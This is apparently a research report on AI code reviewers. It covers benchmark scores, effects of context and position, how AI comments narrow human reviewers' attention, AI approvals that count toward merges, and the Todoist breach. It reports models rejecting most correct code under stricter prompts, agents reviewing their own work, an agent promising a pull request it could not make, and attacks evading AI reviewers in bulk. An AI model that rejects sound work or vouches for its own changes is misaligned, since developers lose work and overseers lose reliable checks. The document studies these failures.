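Suppose again that each of the shop's ten files contains one mistake, and the human reviewer comments on four in production code and one elsewhere. If those five comments become the answer key, a model that finds the same five mistakes scores 100%, even though it misses everything the reviewer missed. A model that finds only the other five scores zero, although it would be far more useful alongside that reviewer.

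Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, built a key of this kind from 350 pull requests in 65 open-source projects and tested eight models on a sample of 100. When the models received the diff with a short summary, they raised between 21% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. (The abstract gives 15% as the lower end, but no model in the results table scored below 21%.)

Kumar recognizes that human reviews are incomplete, so the scoring doesn't treat a correct comment outside the key as a false claim. But the comment earns no credit and lowers the share of the model's comments that count as hits, so a model would lose points for pointing out a real problem in a file that people had skipped.

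The test can't support the paper's conclusion that AI review is far below the level of human experts, because the human reviewers wrote the comments being counted and so could not miss any. A fair comparison would give the same changes to a second group of human reviewers and count how many of the original comments they repeated. Kumar suggests they would repeat 50% to 70%, based on earlier literature, but did not test anyone.

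The choice of pull requests adds another bias. Kumar accepted only those with at least two substantial human comments and favoured those with long discussions. As the Java projects showed, most pull requests get no human comments. Tests like this one therefore leave out the changes that people approved without comment, where an AI reviewer's attention would matter most.

In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer key based only on human reviews can omit. They ran six models on 200 pull requests and had 80 engineers check the models' comments along with the original reviewers' points. Of the 1,505 valid issues on the final list, only 391, or 26%, came from the original reviews. Even this longer list is incomplete, because it includes only problems that a person or one of the six models raised. When the researchers then tested five of the six models against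 the list, GPT-5.2 found the most issues, 47%, but its own comments had been used to build the list.

Bugs discovered after the code was merged make a better answer key for studying what human reviewers miss. Pereira and colleagues took known bugs in Python projects, traced the repaired lines back to the pull request that had last changed them, and tested whether an AI reviewer would have found the bug there. Developers had merged all 174 changes, so human reviewers would score close to zero on this key.

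GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 did best, finding 33.7% and 33.0% of the bugs when each model criticized and revised its own review. They found nearly half of the high-severity bugs and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs, although the judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A company that chose a reviewer by asking developers whether they liked its comments could easily miss the difference in bugs found.

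Finding a third of the bugs people let through would be a substantial improvement, if developers could cope with the false alarms. But the estimate has weaknesses. The last pull request to change a line didn't necessarily introduce the bug, and one project, Django, supplied 63 of the 174 changes. The researchers also used a model to remove bugs that it classified as impossible to detect from the code.

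*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on finding bugs in whole projects instead of single changes. The answer key lists 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 projects fixed over 18 months. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8% of them. Most of the models' reports were not in the key, but a panel of models classified 84% of these as real bugs, and a human grader usually agreed with the panel.

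The models also found similar kinds of bugs to one another, but different kinds from those that maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic, faulty comparisons and similar local errors made up 19% of the models' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. This is some of the best evidence that AI review shifts the gaps in attention, although it concerns types of bug, not types of file. It also suggests that a second AI reviewer would add less than a human one. Many of the models' findings may be unimportant, since maintainers had left those bugs unfixed for at least 18 months.

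Researchers can also plant the problems themselves, as Fregnan and colleagues did with human reviewers. Researchers then know exactly which problems they added, but not which ones the code already had. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used 150 planted errors and counted a correct report of an older defect as a false positive.

| Test | Source of the key | Models or products | Best share found |
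|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Human comments | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Small and Mistral Large 3 | 31% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Human comments turned into tests | Claude Code, Codex, Devin, PR-Agent | 32% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human and AI comments, checked by engineers | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-Coder | 47% |
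| Pereira and colleagues | Bugs fixed later | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemini Code Assist | 34% |
| Paina and colleagues | Bugs fixed later, whole projects | GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3 | 21% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because each test uses a different answer key. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also since released stronger models than any in the table. A model can also do better if it works for longer. When Paina and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of bugs it found rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and the cost rose from $8 to $131.

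### More context can make a review worse

Kumar tested whether seeing more of the surrounding code helps a model find defects that the diff doesn't show. Each model received three versions of the same change. The smallest contained the diff and a summary, and was about 2,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The middle version added related code, and the largest also added an outline of the tests, bringing the total to about 2,500 tokens.

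All eight models did worse with the largest version than with the smallest. On Kumar's scale, where 1 is the best possible score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 with the smallest version to 0.135 with the middle one and 0.122 with the largest. The drop was steepest for issues that depended on unchanged code in the same file, which the extra material should have made easier to find. According to the paper, every model declined at each step, but both Mistral models scored slightly higher with the largest version than with the middle one.

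Kumar's explanation is that the added code drew the models' attention away from the changed lines. The models may also have received less of the change itself. The version with all the extra material was meant to give the diff 40% of its 2,500 tokens, or about 1,000, while the smallest version could use most of its 2,000 tokens for the diff. If a file didn't fit, the software left it out entirely. A repeat of the test should keep the whole diff in every version.

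Zhang and colleagues also report that added context can make AI reviewers perform worse. In their main example, adding three related pieces of code, chosen by a text search, cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's combined score for accuracy and coverage by 31%. But their overall table appears to list the text-search results under the wrong models, because the figures don't match the paper's breakdown by type of issue. When the rows are matched to that breakdown, the added code changes no model's score, including Claude's, by more than 0.7 points out of 100.

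Two studies of vulnerability detection suggest that the choice of context matters more than the amount. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), smaller models such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with the code alone, and adding related functions didn't consistently help. *ChainVul* (2026) added code connected to the root cause of each vulnerability, which raised detection scores by 7.5% to 13.0%. Benchmark designers already know the cause, so they can pick out that code more easily than a reviewer who is still looking for the cause.

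### Position and length

The clearest test of how position affects language models is in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025). It is similar to the experiment in which human reviewers found a corner-case defect less often when its file came last. The study took 15 real vulnerabilities of three common types and moved each one to different places within a file of 4,000 to 25,000 characters. Six models had to detect whether the file contained that type of vulnerability and, if so, identify the line.

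All six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two Mixtral models) did worse when the vulnerability came later in the file. File length mattered too, but less than position. In the longer files, the models' wrong answers also clustered near the beginning. The researchers called this pattern "lost in the end", because research on other tasks had often found that models overlook the middle of a long text. The weakness appeared even though the longest files filled only about a twentieth of GPT-4o's input limit.

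Fatigue may explain why people read the last file less well, but a model doesn't get tired and starts each review afresh. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that the models learned a shortcut from their training data. In the 794 real vulnerable files the researchers collected, the flaws were usually within the first 10,000 characters, and the wrong answers followed a similar pattern. A model that had learned to associate problems with the top of a file would have the same bias in every review.

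Part of the result may be due to the models being allowed to name only one line. A model that named a suspicious line near the top could not report a second problem further down. An AI reviewer that can leave many comments might show a weaker effect.

Splitting the files into pieces and reviewing each one separately raised the share of vulnerabilities found, by an average of 37% at the best piece size for each model. It also produced more false alarms, often because the code that made a line safe was in another piece. Some of the improvement may have come from extra chances to answer, since the model could name a line in every piece.

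All six models are now old, and no one appears to have repeated the position experiment on 2026 models. There is newer evidence about input length. When Paina and colleagues asked coding agents to check a whole project at once, the agents found less than 1% of the known bugs. Dividing each project into small groups of files, with a separate session for each group, raised that share roughly tenfold. This took 740 sessions for 20 projects, so the gain reflects extra effort as well as shorter inputs. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) found that AI reviewers detected 50% to 60% of attacks when they read pull requests one at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they read many pull requests, most of them harmless, in one pass.

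Rahman and colleagues found that human attention also thins as changes grow. But a project can start a fresh AI review for every file at little cost, while a person reviewing ten files separately still has to read all ten. The project would still need a second pass over the whole change to find problems that involve several files.

### Rejecting correct code

A reviewer that objected to every change would find every problem, so a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both. They took more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one, and asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether it met the written requirement. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1, all of which have stronger successors.

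On HumanEval, a well-known set of coding tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct solutions when it had to answer only yes or no. When it also had to explain any rejection and supply a fix, it rejected 73.2%. Its rate of accepting faulty code fell from 2.4% to zero, so the longer instructions made it stricter but hardly better at telling good code from bad. If one change in ten were faulty, GPT-4o with the longer instructions would reject the faulty change and six or seven of the nine correct ones.

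Claude and Gemini shifted in the same direction on these tasks, but much less. Claude went from about 26% to 36%, and Gemini from about 26% to 34%. Nearly half of the mistaken rejections across all five models were for supposed errors in the program's logic. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the task had not stated. Complaints about style were rare.

Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because short task descriptions leave details open. In a real pull request, the surrounding project can settle some of these questions or raise new ones. The result is still a reason for caution about asking a reviewer to explain its objections and propose corrections, as many products do. Jin and Chen propose checking each objection by running the original code and the model's correction through the same tests. This would remove many false alarms where good tests exist, but it would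 help less with build specifications and workflow files, which often have no tests.

### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

A reviewer can be right to block a change but give the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the verdict (whether the reviewer blocked the change) separately from the diagnosis (whether it identified the vulnerability that made the change unsafe). In one case, CodeRabbit blocked a change because of how the new code displayed a secret, but the real vulnerability was a missing check that let a user of one project reach another project's data. Fixing only the reported problem would have left that vulnerability in place.

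Chen and colleagues compared CodeRabbit with their own reviewer, PRGuard, on 31 unsafe changes. Nineteen came from the histories of open-source projects. The other 12 contained vulnerabilities that PRGuard had found and nobody had publicly reported. The researchers confirmed each one with a working demonstration. PRGuard ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro for this comparison. CodeRabbit doesn't disclose its model.

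| | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit named the vulnerability | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard named the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 changes from project histories | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 newly found vulnerabilities | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The two reviewers gave identical verdicts on the 12 new vulnerabilities, but their diagnoses were very different. PRGuard's whole advantage comes from these cases, which the researchers had because an earlier run of PRGuard, using GPT-5.5, had found them. Changing the model doesn't remove the bias in PRGuard's favor, since the rest of the system was the same. On the other 19 changes, the two reviewers named equally many vulnerabilities. By the strictest measure, which also requires a block and supporting evidence from the code, CodeRabbit scored 12 and PRGuard nine.

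The evidence that verdicts can mislead is stronger than the evidence that PRGuard is better. CodeRabbit named the vulnerability in 16 of the 24 cases where the evidence was in the files the change touched, and in none of the seven where it was elsewhere. Searching the whole project isn't enough to find these missed vulnerabilities. The researchers gave OpenAI's Codex agent free access to the code for three especially difficult changes and ran it twice on each. It blocked the change in four of the six runs but never named the right vulnerability.

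Repeated reviews of the same change can also produce different verdicts. A second run of PRGuard on 44 unsafe changes gave a different verdict on up to a quarter of them, depending on the model. One clean review is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and an attacker who could request several reviews might get a favourable one by chance.

Seven of the 12 new vulnerabilities could be identified from the changed lines alone, yet they had remained in widely used software. People can evidently miss such problems, and an AI reviewer can find some of them. The 31 changes came from ordinary development, and nobody is known to have disguised them, although the paper calls them malicious. Detection rates could be lower for deliberately hidden harm.

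### No test moves a defect between kinds of file

None of these evaluations puts the same defect in production code, a test file, a build specification and a workflow file to see where AI reviewers miss it. Several leave out the neglected files. Kumar excluded automated dependency updates and removed most of the contents of test files before showing them to the models. Paina and colleagues had the models check only non-test source files.

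The nearest comparison comes from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), which studied 2,870 pull requests that changed agent instruction files. These files tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. In about 72% of the pull requests, no reviewer raised a real concern about the instructions. A third of the pull requests had review comments, but none about the instruction file.

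The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the full projects and checked whether they raised the same concerns as people. Codex with GPT-5.5 raised 1.3% of them, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 raised 3.2%, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro raised 3.9%. The paper contrasts this with the 20% to 32% that AI reviewers scored on source code in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different problems and different rules for counting a problem as found. A third of the human concerns were that the instructions left something out, and two sensible reviewers could name different omissions. The low scores show that the AI reviewers rarely agreed with people about these files, but not that they would miss a defect here that they would catch in production code.

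Records from the same projects suggest that AI reviewers comment on these files more often than people do. Where only AI reviewers had commented on a pull request, 70% had a comment on the instructions, compared with 47% where only people had. The share with a real concern was also higher, at 40% against 27%. But 19% of the AI comments were about formatting and structure, compared with 3% of the human ones, while people more often pointed out missing or incorrect information. AI review may therefore shift the gap in attention, with more of these files getting comments but a smaller share of the comments dealing with what the instructions say. The two groups contained different pull requests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

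A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could take an ordinary mistake that can occur in any kind of file, such as a wrong time limit, and put it in each kind, keeping the edit's length and position in the diff the same. They would also need correct versions to measure false alarms. Giving the same changes to human reviewers would show whether people and AI reviewers miss the mistake in the same kinds of file.

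## AI reviewers in use and their effect on human reviewers

AI reviewers now read many changes that get no recorded comment from a person, but developers adopt the AI's suggestions much less often than suggestions from people. The most direct evidence that AI reviewers shift human attention comes from an experiment in which reviewers who started from an AI's comments mostly concentrated on the lines it had pointed out.

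### How much reviewing they do

By March 2026, Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and over 12,000 organizations had it review every pull request automatically, according to GitHub. It averaged about 5.1 comments per review and left none in 29% of reviews.

GitHub has since changed how Copilot filters its findings. Pogorelec reports that in tests on 1.4 million pull requests, the two cheaper review levels, Lite and Balanced, left just over one finding per review. Lite runs four AI reviewers and publishes a finding only if enough of them report it, so it can drop a real bug that only one of them notices. A file without AI comments is therefore as hard to interpret as a file without human comments.

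GitHub estimates that Lite caught 57% of issues, Balanced 61%, and the most thorough level, Max, 67%. These figures are much higher than in most of the independent tests, where the best reviewers found a fifth to a third of issues. The newer models and multiple reviewers may explain some of the difference. But nobody has a complete list of the problems in 1.4 million real pull requests, so the estimates depend heavily on how GitHub counted the issues that Copilot missed.

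### What they comment on

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared human and AI reviewers on the same 300 open-source projects. They collected 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Each project had at least 100 AI-reviewed pull requests, so the sample covers heavy users of AI review. AI reviewers started 55.7% of the conversations.

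More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement to the code or pointed out a defect. People's comments covered more subjects. When they reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their comments asked about the purpose or design of the change, for example why the author was removing something. People also commented more on testing and explained how the project does things.

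A reviewer who asks why a change is needed can catch one that works correctly but shouldn't be there. If a developer adds a permission to the online shop's workflow file, the file may contain no error, and the useful comment is "Why does this job need it?" AI reviewers seldom ask such questions. Nearly 88% of their comments on human-written code identified a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything.

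The products also differ in how often they comment on defects. About 40% of all AI comments concerned defects, but the share was 99% for Cursor's reviewer and 20% for Claude Code. A project's choice of product therefore partly determines which problems get attention.

Zhong and colleagues sorted comments by subject, not by kind of file, but their figures offer some indirect evidence about files. To measure how suggestions affected the code's complexity, they kept only adopted suggestions that changed source code, and excluded documentation and configuration files. This left about 38% of the adopted AI suggestions and 24% of the adopted human ones. Adopted human suggestions may therefore have concerned files other than source code more often than AI ones did, which would mean that AI reviewers had inherited the gap or even widened it. The difference could also be due to other exclusions, such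 as suggestions in programming languages that the measuring tool doesn't support.

### How often comments lead to edits

On GitHub, a reviewer can propose replacement code that the author can accept directly. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if the author changed the line in question, the result was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the edit was still there after the merge. The table's counts of adopted suggestions were calculated from the published totals and rates.

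| | People | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Number adopted | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
| Suggestions about defects | 616 | 33,019 |
| Share of those adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| Number of those adopted | about 330 | about 5,500 |

AI reviewers and people contributed almost the same number of adopted suggestions, although developers adopted AI suggestions at a lower rate. AI reviewers contributed far more of the adopted suggestions about defects. This comparison favors AI reviewers because the table includes only proposed code, and people often describe a defect in words and leave the author to write the correction. A language model also sorted the comments by type, so some may be misclassified. Even so, developers made thousands of edits that followed AI suggestions about defects.

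About 73,000 suggestions were never adopted. Some were wrong, some were correct but too minor to bother with, and others were in pull requests that the project never merged. If authors get used to rejecting five suggestions out of six, they may also reject an important one.

The difference is smaller when any related edit is counted, not just adopted code. Such edits followed 47.6% of human reviews of human-written code and 24.5% of AI reviews. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex, cites earlier work in which 60% to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved. These figures measure different things, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. Since August, GitHub has let developers record why they are resolving a Copilot comment, which could help separate false alarms from correct warnings that developers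 chose not to act on.

Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment, compared with about half of those between people. Most AI comments also had no related edit, although some authors may have corrected the code without replying.

Adopted AI suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did. Zhong and colleagues treat this as a reason for human oversight. The difference may arise partly because a larger share of the AI suggestions concerned defects, and fixing a defect often means adding a check.

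### Where people look after an AI has commented

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found in an experiment that AI help led reviewers to raise more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers with professional experience. The developers reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors.

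The researchers asked each developer to do three reviews, each under a different condition. In the first, the developers worked alone. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, which imitated an AI reviewer that finds everything it should, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written that review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that it was automatically generated.

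| | Alone | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines with comments, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Developers raised about 4.7 issues of their own when they had ChatGPT's review (11.8 minus 7.1), compared with 7.7 when they worked alone. Some of this drop is harmless, because ChatGPT had already reported issues they would otherwise have found themselves.

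The planted issues give a better test. Developers working alone found half of them in a typical review, and ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% on average. If the developers had still found half of the issues that ChatGPT missed, the combined result would have been about 71%, but it was again about 50%. Both probably found the easier issues, so some overlap is likely, but a result no better than working alone suggests that the developers searched the rest of the code less thoroughly.

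Developers commented on about as many lines per review, on average, with AI help as without it. Across all 24 reviews, however, those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 23% fewer different lines than those who worked alone, because they tended to choose the same places. This matters most to projects that use several reviewers so that one notices what another misses, since a second reviewer adds less if all of them start from the same AI comments.

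The experiment is small, and the researchers call for replications. For the planted issues, the estimate is compatible with ChatGPT's review either halving or doubling a developer's odds of finding one. The researchers report no significance test for the difference in lines. Comments are only an indirect sign of what people read, which eye tracking could measure better.

The conclusion about severity is weaker than it sounds, because the two outside developers who rated the issues agreed with each other only modestly. On a scale from 1 to 3, their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted issues and 1.6 for ChatGPT's additional issues. Most of the planted issues made the code harder to maintain rather than making it behave wrongly, so the experiment provides little evidence about serious security flaws.

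A better model would find more of the issues, but the third condition suggests that developers using it might still search less widely than they would alone. Even when given a complete and correct review, developers commented on fewer different lines than those who worked alone. They also didn't save time, because they had to understand and check each comment. The differences in time were not statistically significant. They still raised more than five issues of their own on average, so they hadn't simply accepted the supplied review and stopped.

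Each task involved a single small program, so the experiment can't show whether people also neglect whole files that an AI reviewer doesn't comment on. If they do, path filters become more important, because a person who follows Copilot's comments would have little reason to open a lockfile that Copilot skips.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own. Ordinary use tends to reverse this order. Copilot's median review takes about four minutes at the Lite and Balanced levels, while people often take hours to start, so its comments are usually there before they begin. Hiding the comments would make reviewing somewhat less efficient, because people would spend time finding problems the AI had already reported. A project could limit this lost time by hiding the comments only for sensitive changes, or from only one of two human reviewers.

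Human comments can direct attention too. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues on earlier comments, a reviewer's comment about an easily forgotten check helped participants find a second bug of the same type. An AI reviewer's comments could help in the same way if they pointed to kinds of problem that people usually forget, instead of mainly raising minor ones.

### AI-written changes and merges without discussion

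Coding agents are increasing the number of changes that projects have to review. OpenAI's Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Much of the research on how people review such changes uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by the coding agents Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

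Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests from AIDev, all in projects with at least 100 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark). About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% showed any human participation. A comparison covering projects that had both AI-written and human-written changes gives a different result, so these figures alone don't show that people approve AI-written changes with little scrutiny.

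| In the same projects | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Human review comments per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |

People helped review almost the same share of both. The high figure for unreviewed changes therefore seems to depend more on which projects use coding agents than on how reviewers treat AI-written code.

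About 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Excluding those instructions and messages to other automated tools, people wrote about 40% fewer comments per AI-written change than per human-written change. The remaining comments include brief ones such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so simpler AI-written changes could account for part of the gap.

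Zhong and colleagues found, by contrast, that conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed AI-written code. The two results are compatible because the first measures comments per change and the second measures comments in conversations that had already started. Longer conversations don't necessarily mean closer reading. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request, and the agent offered to do so before saying it couldn't create pull requests.

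When people do comment on particular lines of AI-written changes, they often raise documentation, code structure and style, testing, and security, according to a study of 19,450 comments summarized in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, studied pull requests that nobody discussed. Of 7,191 AI-written pull requests to popular Python projects, 69.8% had no comments. Codex wrote 4,557 of the 4,762 uncommented pull requests that projects had closed, and projects merged 95.7% of those. The results therefore mostly describe Codex.

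A change that was merged silently may still have been read. The developer who asked Codex for it may have read the code before opening the pull request, and may also have merged it. In that case, nobody else on the project reviewed the change, and the public record doesn't show whether the developer read it.

Hasan and colleagues scanned the code before and after each silent change. They found that 36.9% of the changes increased the project's total complexity and 30.6% increased the number of quality warnings. They concluded that neither measure explains which changes projects accepted. Total complexity is a poor sign of bad code, since adding almost any function raises it. But their own figures for Codex do show a difference in warnings, which increased in 46.6% of the rejected changes, compared with 29.8% of the accepted ones. With about 200 rejected changes, this difference is unlikely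 to be due to chance. Whoever made these silent decisions apparently had some information about quality, though perhaps only from automated checks.

These studies draw on the same collection, so they don't confirm each other as independent samples would. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* warns that papers based on AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about the size of AI-written changes, how often projects accept them and how much effort their review takes. The conclusions depend on which agents and projects each paper includes.

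### Security-related changes by AI agents

Closer reading should matter most when an agent works on security. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) used keywords and a language model to pick 675 security-related changes from the same 33,596. Projects had merged 52.4% of them, closed 32.4% without merging and left the rest open. Ghaleb found a merge rate of about 70% for AI-written changes of all kinds. Reviewers may therefore be more cautious about security, but a different mix of agents could also explain the gap.

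The researchers then ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on the code before and after each change. It reported at least one new problem in 104 changes, or 15.4%. More than a third of the reported problems were inefficient text-matching rules, which an attacker can sometimes use to slow a program down. Others were more serious, such as building a system command from user-supplied text. Semgrep's reports are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and the tool can miss problems that don't match its patterns.

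Rabbi and colleagues report that projects still merged many of the flawed changes, and that rejections often resulted from inactivity or missing tests. A lower merge rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers found the security problems.

Running Semgrep on every such change would be an easy improvement that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. An AI reviewer could then check mainly for mistakes that fixed patterns can't match, such as a missing check on who may see a customer's order.

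### Changes that only an AI reads

The strongest argument for AI review is that people already leave many changes unread, or at least without comment. In the projects with both human-written and AI-written pull requests, AI reviewers were the only recorded reviewers for 35% of the human-written ones and 41% of the AI-written ones. If people would not have reviewed those changes, even an AI reviewer that finds a third of the problems is a clear gain.

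An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, whereas people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code left fewer comments on specific lines as they went on. It is also cheap enough to use on changes that nobody has time to review. In GitHub's tests, Copilot's median cost was $0.19 at the Lite level and $1.18 at Balanced. Copilot can now also review very large changes and bots' changes, which people could easily neglect.

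AI reviewers do not tire, but they can still review some changes more closely than others. Copilot's Adaptive setting chooses the review level from the complexity and risk of each change. GitHub suggests that Lite may be enough for a documentation update, while a change to how users log in benefits from Max, which had a median cost of $7.90. This is a sensible use of money as long as Copilot rates the risk correctly, but a harmful change that looks routine could get the lightest review, as it might from a person.

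These studies also don't show how many of the changes would have had a human reviewer if no AI had been available. Some teams may have stopped reviewing routine changes because Copilot covers them, much as reviewers in Pandas and Spark may have read tests less once an automated run showed that they passed. If so, AI review replaced human review of those changes. A company could test this by introducing AI review in randomly chosen projects first and comparing how often people comment in those projects and in the others.

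AI reviewers may also lack independence when they review AI-written code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed AI-written code, and in 94% of them an agent was reviewing its own work. Such an agent might well repeat the mistake it made when writing the code. Using a different model offers some protection. On GitHub's own benchmark of 219 changes, two models from different companies together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup at the same budget.

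### When an AI's approval counts

When an AI reviewer only comments on a change, a person can still catch problems it misses. GitHub now also allows an AI reviewer's approval to count towards the required number of approvals, in which case a change can get through with a problem the AI missed.

An AI reviewer that only advises can improve the overall result even if the human reviewer relies on it and reads much less carefully, but replacing the human with a weaker AI reviewer makes the result worse. Suppose a project receives 100 faulty changes, of which a person alone would catch 50 and an AI reviewer alone would catch 30. If the AI comments and the person still catches half of the 70 it misses, together they catch 65. If the person relies on the AI and reads less carefully, the total falls, but it drops below 50 only if the person catches fewer than about 29% of those 70 (30 + 0.29 × 70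 ≈ 50). If the AI's approval replaces the person's, the project catches 30.

If the human reviewer would have approved a change without reading it, they would have caught nothing, so the AI's approval is an improvement on theirs. A project deciding whether to allow AI approvals therefore needs to know how well its people now review each kind of file.

Commenting and approving also call for different thresholds for acting on a suspicion. Vendors have good reason to keep weak suspicions out of comments, and GitHub's motto for Copilot's comments is "Silence is better than noise". But a weak suspicion may be enough reason to ask a person to look before a change is approved. A product that does both should be able to withhold approval over a concern it wouldn't publish as a comment.

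Every Copilot review on GitHub also includes an assessment of whether the change is ready for approval, even where Copilot isn't allowed to approve it. GitHub lets people decide what to do with the assessment. A tired reviewer who sees a change marked as ready has an obvious reason to stop early, but Tufano and colleagues tested comments, not verdicts, so their results don't show how strongly such a label affects people.

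Anthropic offers a similar feature in public beta. In a policy file, a project can set how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lists ways in which a change can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it:

- GitHub requires one approval, and Claude's counts as that one.
- The policy requires one person, and the author counts as that person.
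- The policy lets Claude approve without first requiring a review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

The last case would surprise many developers, who would reasonably assume that someone or something has read any approved code. A project can avoid it by letting Claude approve a change only after Anthropic's separate review service has passed it. A pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval, because Anthropic applies the version of the policy that the project has already accepted.

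Both products let a project decide file by file where a person is needed. Anthropic's example requires two people for billing code but one person for test fixtures (sample data for tests), once the AI review has passed. This is a reasonable way to save reviewers' time, but a project that follows the same reasoning will tend to allow AI approval for the files that people already read least, which could turn an informal habit of reading them less into a rule. Projects should keep requiring human approval for build specifications, workflow files and any kind of file that their AI reviewer's path filters skip.

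## Where harmful changes were placed in recorded incidents

In November 2026, an attacker got into the to-do list service Todoist by altering workflow files, and the company's AI reviewer treated the changes as normal. In other well-documented cases, attackers placed harmful changes in test data, build files and tool settings. Several of them had enough access to bypass review, so a more attentive reviewer would not have stopped them.

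### The Todoist breach

Doist, which makes Todoist, said in its incident report that the attacker used "a stolen credential associated with our version control system". A version control system stores a project's files in a repository and records every change to them. In the report, quoted in SafeinAI's *Todoist says an attacker copied sign-in details from some older accounts* (2026), Doist also said it had not established how the attacker got the credential.

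The attack went unnoticed for almost 27 hours. *Todoist : une cyberattaque expose les données de milliers d’utilisateurs* (Lazzaroni, 2026) is the source of the times below.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nov. 22, 14:04 | The attacker began using the stolen credential, then altered workflow files in three repositories to collect more credentials |
| Nov. 23, 06:06 | The attacker obtained a credential with administrative rights over the employees' login system, and used it to take over an employee's account |
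| 08:20–08:22 | The attacker created new accounts to keep this access |
| 09:08 | The attacker could query databases and run commands on the systems that serve customers |
| 12:45–12:51 | The attacker downloaded account records |
| 17:01 | Monitoring software flagged an unexpected administrator account |

The records belonged to about 6% of users and contained email addresses, account creation dates and password hashes, which are scrambled copies of passwords. Doist had made the hashes with an outdated method that is easier to attack. For much smaller groups of users, the attacker also took tokens that connect Todoist to other services, or searched tasks and comments for passwords and keys. Doist found no changes to the application's own code.

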